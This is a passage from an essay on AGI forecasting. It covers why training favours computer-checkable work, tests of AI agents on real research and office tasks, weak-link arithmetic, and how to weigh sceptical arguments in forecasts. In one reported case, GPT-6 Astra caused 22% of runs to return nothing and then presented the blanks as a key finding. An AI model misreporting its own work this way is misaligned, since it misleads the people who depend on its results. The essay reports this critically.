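The calculation is right, but nearly all of those tasks have no pattern, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, and no machine of feasible size could do them either. LeCun does not infer a limit on machines from the calculation. He has long expected machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, and he said his disagreement with Hassabis was largely about vocabulary.

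### Why training favours work that a computer can check

The more serious argument concerns reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. Suppose a skill takes a million attempts to learn. If a program can check each one for a tenth of a cent, the checking costs $1,000. If experts paid $100 an hour need half an hour for each, it costs $50 million and occupies 250 of them for a year. Developers will therefore train hardest on skills that programs can check, such as programming and mathematics.

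Experts also disagree with one another. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained on such verdicts would learn partly from chance and partly from the reviewers' tastes, and adding reviewers would average out only the chance.

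This is an evaluation problem. Practice and training on machine-written text both depend on some way to sort good attempts from bad, and people find it hard to judge work that is better than their own. The problem would affect several of the routes beyond human level that Genewein and colleagues describe, including AI systems that improve their successors, since a person or system must recognise which successor is better.

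Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will soon do AI research by itself, but Kapoor et al. object that most tests of this ability use tasks where success is easy to verify.

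Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, expect AI's effects to become more uneven because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their test covers eleven lucrative fields, including chip design and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and property.

### Tests on real work

Kirgis and colleagues, who include Kapoor and his two co-authors, looked for the divide with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the research questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so that no agent could look up the findings. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for computing, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

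The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rejected both without hesitation. The agents had proposed hypotheses similar to the original authors', but discarded them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

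Poor evaluation only partly explains these failures, because the agents received usable feedback and didn't know how to act on it. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same complaints as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of starting again.

The papers fell so far short that the result is hard to dismiss, even though there were only two of them, the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that completed a task that was also long and messy but had a definite end. It built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's store, with one human intervention after it forgot where some credentials were.

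Epoch AI has tested AI on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), its researcher Anson Ho argued that even carefully built tests are a poor guide to which jobs AI can do, and models failed at all the tasks he gave them from his own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye extended the exercise to five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. They scored each result by the share it met of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

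The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They were better at coding and data analysis than at work that takes judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with six models, graded by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are almost level on Epoch's capabilities index, so the index misses something that matters for office work. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also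 preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for developers who hope to use models as judges where no automatic check exists.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines the tasks that the company's researchers delegate to agents. It estimates that for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

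Those last two figures don't fit the divide neatly. A computer can measure whether serving code runs faster, so on the simple account agents should be good at speeding it up. But engineers have already tuned this code heavily, which leaves little room to improve it, and companies publish little of their best work, so agents have few examples to learn from. Automatic checking helps a great deal, but some tasks that are easy to check are still very hard to do.

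The OpenAI figures describe tasks that researchers thought worth handing over, so they probably overstate the agents' ability. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures, and noted that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that agents rarely did high-level planning. The Rundown AI pointed out that the September success rates left out uncertain outcomes, and that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

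### Whether the gaps are closing

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's result with what a paid professional delivered and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the highest automation rate rose from 2.5% at the test's launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The increase took eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

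Most of this work cannot be checked automatically, so the rise is evidence that progress continues on tasks without automatic checks. Another rise by the same factor would take the rate to almost exactly 100%, though the remaining projects are presumably harder. Some of the gain came from giving the agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised the result as a demanding client would. The Decoder judged that none of the three Fable 5 examples shown would pass as finished work.

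Models score much lower on a harder test. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes projects that would take weeks, which a model has to piece together from thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

A model can be quite competent and still get such a low figure. Misses compound over a list of requirements, as errors do over the steps of a robot's chore. If misses are independent, a model that meets each of 20 requirements 82% of the time completes only 2% of such tasks, while one that meets each 98% of the time completes 67%. Models can therefore look useless at whole jobs for years while they improve steadily at the parts, and then become useful quite suddenly. Epoch has seen this on a small scale. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its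 test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

It is less clear whether the chasm is growing, as Kapoor and colleagues believe it is. If ability at open-ended work trails ability at checkable work by two years, the gap between them widens while both are accelerating, yet no task stays out of reach for more than two extra years. The shadow evaluations covered two papers in a single summer, so they can show a gap but not a trend. Distinguishing a lag from a barrier would take repeated measurements of both kinds of work on a common scale, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

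### What one slow part does to a job

The few tasks that AI does poorly can limit how much it speeds up a whole job. Suppose AI makes 90% of a 100-hour job 100 times faster and does nothing for the rest. The first part takes 0.9 hours and the second still takes 10, so the job takes 10.9 hours and goes about 9 times faster. Even if the first part took no time, the job would go only 10 times faster. The same calculation applies to research that has to wait for experiments, with the waiting in place of the human work.

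By the same calculation, cutting the unassisted share from 10% to 5% would make the job 17 times faster, far more than any further improvement to the other 90% could. Genewein and colleagues note that this kind of bottleneck increases the pressure to automate it.

Checking takes time as well. Suppose that a task takes a person one hour, that checking an agent's attempt takes c hours, and that the agent succeeds with probability s. Someone who delegates the task and redoes it after each failure spends on average

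c + (1 − s)

hours, so delegating saves time only if s is larger than c. With OpenAI's 46% success rate and checks that take six minutes, the average is 0.64 hours. With a 25% success rate and checks that take 20 minutes, it is 1.08 hours, which is worse than not using the agent. Open-ended work suffers twice, because agents fail at it more often and their failures take longer to spot. Agents aren't free either. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers run up $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents.

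The ninefold figure assumes that nothing can replace the slow part, which is often too pessimistic. A laboratory short of people with good judgement about which experiment to run can run fifty and keep the best. But where one bad step ruins the product, as with a wrong dose in a drug trial, speeding up the other steps does not help. Even a ninefold gain would be enormous in most jobs, so weak links are a better argument against predictions of thousandfold speed-ups than against large change.

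### Whether combined systems fill the gaps

Kelly's claim that no single entity will do everything better than people is much weaker if the entity can consist of several models. Different models already lead in different fields. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 167 for software engineering, 3 points above GPT-6 Astra, which leads in mathematics. Kan and colleagues likewise found that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but was weak at software engineering. A program that sends each task to the strongest model would remove such gaps, but the gain is modest, since 3 points is about three months of progress.

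Combining models helps much less with weaknesses they all share. On 31 of the 91 tasks in the test built from emails and transcripts, no model met even half of the requirements. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their evaluations with a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software around it, and saw nearly all the same failures. Such overlap is unsurprising, because the leading companies train their models on similar data with similar methods.

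Making several attempts also helps only if there is a way to choose between them. If two models each miss 35% of the requirements on a list, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same requirement only about 12% of the time. Benefiting from this requires knowing which model got each requirement right. That is trivial where a computer can check the answer. Elsewhere the evaluation problem applies again, and a judge that prefers its own work will often choose badly.

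### Uneven and still ahead

A system with uneven abilities could still surpass people at every task. It might be slightly better than the best human at some tasks and a thousand times better at others. People have a similar advantage over chimpanzees in nearly everything except a few feats of memory, and those exceptions have not changed which species has power over the other. The definition of general superhuman capability also allows for a few exceptions.

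Present systems are some way short of that, even leaving aside the physical skills in Moravec's paradox. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The word "jagged" goes back to a 2023 experiment that Mollick and colleagues ran with 758 consultants. On tasks that suited the AI of the time, consultants who used it did more work, faster and better. On a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it. The two kinds of task looked about equally hard, so users couldn't tell which ones the AI could handle.

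A remaining weakness matters most when an opponent can steer the system towards it, as an amateur did with the Go program KataGo, and least when a person can easily make up for it. A company that still needs human editors for its charts has a small problem, but one that needs human scientists to choose every research direction still has its main bottleneck.

The claim that intelligence has many dimensions does not by itself set a limit on machines. The argument from checking does support a claim that their ability will be uneven, with gaps roughly where only slow and expensive human judgement can establish the quality of the work. It does not show how long those gaps will last. Several gaps closed within months in 2026, including the one on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, while choosing which problems are worth solving remained almost entirely a human job.

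## How far each argument should move a forecast

Few sceptics quantify their doubts, and the people who publish numbers often forecast different things. Before adjusting a forecast, it helps to know which milestone it covers and what chance of failure it already includes.

### What current forecasts cover

The most carefully defined figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May this research group surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

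- It outperforms the professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but expected it in 2047.

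The dates therefore assume that the milestone arrives this century, which excludes the cases that impossibility arguments are about. Including them gives 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these figures, the milestone becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

The remaining 20% covers "never", but also arrival after 2100, a lasting ban, and a system that exists but that half the panel declines to call AGI. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers objected that, on a similar question, it had treated a forecast of what panellists would say as a forecast of what would happen.

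On Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, about 1,900 people forecast a different event, which requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test. The judges can send text, images and audio, and they try to expose the machine. A copy of the question on the betting site Manifold, under the same title, repeats that condition. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* adds that the system must have robotic skills, such as assembling a car from written instructions. In late 2026 the crowd's median date on Metaculus was 15 April 2030. In mid-2026 the middle half of the crowd's probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

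The Metaculus milestone includes manual work and the panel's does not, yet the Metaculus date is about 20 years earlier. The two groups evidently differ far more in their views about AI than in their definitions.

Metaculus forecasters also give much less probability to "never". In 2025 they put 1.7% of their probability on dates after 2199. For a weaker version of the milestone, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), they put 2.2% on dates after 2200. A machine that met the stronger definition would almost certainly meet the weaker one, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Both figures probably reflect the shape of the curves people drew more than any considered view about permanent limits.

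Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast for the AI Futures Project. They think a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

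Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029. The change was mainly due to METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

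These forecasts can change a lot in a short time. According to The Decoder, the Metaculus date moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. If an argument changes a forecast by only a point or two, its effect is too small to notice among changes this large.

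### Turning an argument into a number

Let F be a forecaster's probability that general superhuman AI will arrive by some date, before considering a particular impossibility argument. Let c be the probability that the argument is sound and applies to the machines in question. If it is sound and does apply, the milestone never arrives, so the forecast becomes

F × (1 − c)

If F is 60% and c is 2%, the result is 58.8%. The 2% is only illustrative, as are the other probabilities in the worked examples below.

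The probability c that an argument rules out superhuman AI is usually small because several things must all be true. For Penrose's argument, the brain must use uncomputable physics, the abilities that matter must depend on that physics, and engineers must be unable to build another device that uses it. If these have probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, c is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2%. Finding a flaw in the argument removes one reason to believe its conclusion but does not reduce c to zero, because the conclusion could still be true.

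An argument that AI needs more computing than expected moves the forecast date instead. Suppose superhuman AI needs 1,000 times more computing than a forecaster assumed. If effective computing grows tenfold a year, the conservative rate that Genewein and colleagues use, the delay is three years. If spending on hardware stops growing, better chips and algorithms still give 4.5-fold growth a year, and the delay is about four and a half years. If algorithms stop improving too, only the 1.5-fold annual gain from chips is left, and the delay is 17 years.

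The effect of a delay on a forecast depends on the date. Suppose a forecaster shares the panel's probabilities (20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100), then learns of an obstacle that adds five years. The new probability for 2050 is the old one for 2045. Linear interpolation between the 2039 and 2050 figures gives 31%, a loss of nine points. The probability for 2100 falls by only about three points. If the forecaster is only 50% sure of the delay, both losses are halved. By contrast, an impossibility argument lowers the probability for every date by the same proportion.

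How far an unevenness argument should move a forecast depends on how many separate abilities the milestone requires. Suppose the milestone covers 20 kinds of work, and AI has a 95% chance of mastering each by a given date. The chance of mastering all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, if the outcomes are independent, and 95% if they all succeed or fail together. The panel's milestone includes every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession that AI had not mastered could delay it for years while AI transformed all the others.

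### Updating on results

Evidence should change confidence in a limit according to how much better one side predicted it. Suppose that before 2026 someone gave a 20% probability to a limit that would keep AI from going beyond human mathematics. Suppose also that the year's results were 10% likely if the limit was real and 50% likely if it was not. Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.02 / 0.42 ≈ 5%

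The forecast rises as the limit becomes less credible. If this person had given superhuman AI a 75% chance without the limit and no chance with it, the results would raise their overall probability from 60% to 71%.

The same results should not change the probability of a limit if they were equally likely with or without it. Someone who thinks a shortage of data will hold robots back would have been no more surprised by the Navier–Stokes result than anyone else, so a 20% belief in that limit should stay at 20%.

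In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues against the AI Futures Project that the METR report gives people who already believed in a ceiling set by scarce data no reason to abandon that belief. The report concerns how fast AI is automating AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time accept that this research will speed up, but think the next step, beating experts in every field, will be slow because data from other fields are hard to collect.

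### Counting each argument once

The forecasters had already heard most of the sceptical arguments. Metaculus lists factors that might change the date, including a loss of funding if an AI bubble bursts, delays in grid connections, export controls on chips and a war over Taiwan. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Someone who takes the panel's date of 2050 and adds ten years for scarce data and power therefore counts those constraints twice.

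It is safer to adjust only for the difference between one's own confidence in an argument and the confidence already in the forecast. If a group gives an impossibility argument probability c₀ and the reader gives it c₁, the group's forecast should be multiplied by

(1 − c₁) / (1 − c₀)

If a reader gives the argument a probability of 10% and a group gives it 2%, the reader would cut the group's 60% forecast to about 55%. But groups seldom publish c₀, the probability they give the argument. The panel's 20% for "not by 2100" and the 1.7% on Metaculus are only upper bounds on the probability those groups give to permanent limits of every kind.

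A related mistake is to treat arguments that rest on the same premise as if they were independent. Suppose that three arguments each have a 10% chance of identifying a real barrier. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and a 60% forecast falls to 44%. If all three depend on one premise, the chance is still 10%, and the forecast falls only to 54%. Many sceptical arguments, as Guerzhoy found, are at bottom about learning from data, and ten articles making that point in different words deserve little more weight than one. Arguments from Gödel's theorem and from the electricity supply share almost no premises, so each should lower the forecast separately.

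Ignoring how steps depend on each other can also make superhuman AI look much too unlikely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of necessary steps. For example, ten steps at 60% each give 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. One critic replied that the steps tend to succeed together, because a world that massively expands its supply of chips and power is also one where AI becomes cheap to run. Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and people find it hard to estimate probabilities that way consistently.

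Optimists can also count one piece of evidence several times. Lifland and colleagues list five simple forecasting models that put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but most draw on figures about Anthropic, and several use its employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Those estimates reached twelvefold in October 2026. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and he doubts that it would. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models, the median answer was 30% of their computing or 40% of their colleagues, which Tadepalli calculates implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. If he is right, several of the five forecasting models fail for the same reason.

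### Human level and far beyond it

A forecast of superintelligence has at least two parts, the chance of reaching human level by some date and the chance of then getting far beyond it in the time left. If these are 60% and 70%, the chance of superintelligence is 42%. Some arguments affect only the second part. If the slowness of experiments cuts the 70% to 50%, the chance of superintelligence falls to 30%, while the chance of human-level AI stays at 60%.

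In mid-2026 the Metaculus crowd forecast that superintelligence would follow the weaker kind of AGI after about 28 months, with a middle range of 8 to 117 months. That width reflects a real disagreement about whether more AI research is enough to get from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats every expert. Lifland and colleagues model the step that way, but sceptics, as Tadepalli describes them, still dispute it. AI that matches people in one field can therefore refute a limit at or below the human level, but it is weak evidence about higher limits.

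### The record of over-optimism

Both sides have a long history of confident mistakes. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Turing had more cautiously predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer could fool an average questioner 30% of the time in five minutes of conversation. Chatbots did this convincingly only in the 2020s, a couple of decades later than he expected.

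AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who noted that the pioneers of each new method made optimistic predictions, many reasonable at the time, and were then disappointed. He concluded that their failures should make forecasters more cautious.

It is possible to put a rough figure on that caution. An earlier Open Philanthropy report imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who had to forecast AGI from very little information. A simple rule for such a person is to start with a yearly chance f and, after n years without success, to lower it to

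1 / (1/f + n)

If the yearly chance f started at 1%, 70 years of failure lower it to 1/170, or about 0.6%, a cut of less than half. The rule also leaves out what people have since learned about machines' progress, which is now the more important evidence.

Recent optimists have a mixed record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad in 2025, had come true. The failed predictions included Geoffrey Hinton's view that radiologists would soon be obsolete and Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so its results don't represent forecasters in general.

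### The record of limit claims

The best-known limit claim in the history of neural networks is in *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. They studied networks with a single layer of adjustable weights and proved that there are things such networks cannot do. The simplest example is to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

for some weights w₁ and w₂ and some threshold t. To get the right answer when only one input is on, both w₁ and w₂ must exceed t. To output 0 when both inputs are off, t must be at least 0. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds t as well, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

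The theorem that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, is correct. A network with a second layer can compute it by working out whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then combining the two answers. Minsky and Papert wrongly suspected that adding layers would not help much in general. Later arguments for limits often failed in the same way, by extending a sound observation about one kind of system to its successors.

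AI Impacts collected claims of this sort from before 2020. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni showed that the networks of the time failed to combine familiar instructions in new ways. In 2023 they published a network that did so about as well as people. In 2018 sceptics said that AI had failed for decades at answering open-ended questions and at handling objects with a robot arm. AI now does the first routinely but is still unreliable at the second. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that human-level AI would take hundreds of years, like other hard scientific problems. He pointed out that physicists took 99 years to detect the gravitational waves that Einstein had predicted. Eight years are far too few to settle that forecast, although progress since then makes it look less likely.

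Guerzhoy gives a more recent case. In 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors suggested that programs like ChatGPT might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to people. Current chatbots explain the sentence correctly.

Sceptics and specialists badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. The Navier–Stokes result came 21 months after the survey. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive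 scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

He found the same pattern on other measures over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Things the company heads expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen. Forecasters have also disagreed about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The election forecaster Nate Silver thought it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions.

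Although some forecasts were too slow, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for five tests related to AI research. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions they answered in 2022.

Optimists have been most wrong about when machines would replace people in whole jobs, and sceptics have been most wrong about particular abilities, especially ones that a computer can check. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to a claim that machines will never do some specific intellectual task, and should add time to any forecast that they will soon do everything in an occupation.

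### The arguments compared

The ratings below are judgements of how far each argument should move a 60% forecast of general superhuman capability in cognitive work by 2050, made by someone who had not yet considered the arguments. Negligible means a change of less than one percentage point, small one to five, moderate five to fifteen, and large more than fifteen. A published forecast should move less, since its makers have already allowed for most of the costs.

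| Argument | Kind of claim | What it would delay or block | Evidence so far | Size of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains do something uncomputable | Impossibility | Blocks human-like understanding in digital machines | Ordinary chips produced major proofs in 2026, and nobody has found the physics | Negligible: several doubtful premises must all hold |
| Brains are too complex to model | Impossibility, but only for exact copies | Blocks copying a particular person's mind | Chatbots converse well without a predictive theory of conversation | Negligible: developers are not copying brains |
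| Algorithms cannot tell what is relevant | Method | Blocks systems with fixed goals and categories | Models master unfamiliar games but still misjudge open-ended research | Small: the weakness is real but looks trainable |
| Human-like ability is intractable to learn | Method, though presented as impossibility | Blocks learners with no suitable assumptions | The proof covers arbitrary data, not human behaviour | Negligible: engineers can choose suitable assumptions |
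| Some problems are hard for any algorithm | Impossibility, for exact worst cases | Blocks perfect answers to some problems | Good approximate answers are often easy to find | Negligible: people face the same limit |
| Some events are unpredictable | Impossibility, for particular forecasts | Blocks a large lead over people at those forecasts | The best AI and human forecasters are roughly level | Negligible: a narrow lead is still a lead |
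| Some facts need slow experiments | Cost | Delays medicine, biology and hardware | AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, which needs no laboratory | Small for beating individual scientists, moderate for beating whole fields |
| Human-written text is running out | Cost | Delays gains from pretraining | Prediction errors fell faster in 2026, not slower | Small: practice and better data have made up for it |
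| Imitation stops at the human level | Method | Blocks systems trained only on human writing | AI settled problems that no person had solved | Small: developers already train by reinforcement learning |
| Thinking needs a body | Method | Leaves gaps in knowledge of sensation and movement | Text-trained systems reason well, and cameras and tools fill some gaps | Negligible: the gaps matter little in most office work |
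| Robots lack data | Cost | Delays nursing, plumbing and other manual work | The best home robots finish about half their chores | Large if the milestone includes manual work, otherwise negligible |
| Energy and chips are limited | Cost | Limits how many capable machines can run | Chips kept improving in 2026, while grid connections take years | Small: it restricts numbers more than ability |
| Each improvement costs more than the last | Cost | Delays progress once spending stops multiplying | No plateau yet, but spending cannot grow at this rate for long | Moderate: a slowdown before 2050 is likely, at an unknown level |
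| Training favours work that a computer can check | Unevenness | Delays work that depends on slow human judgement | No model met an employer's full standard in November 2026, though scores are rising | Moderate, or large if the milestone requires every occupation |
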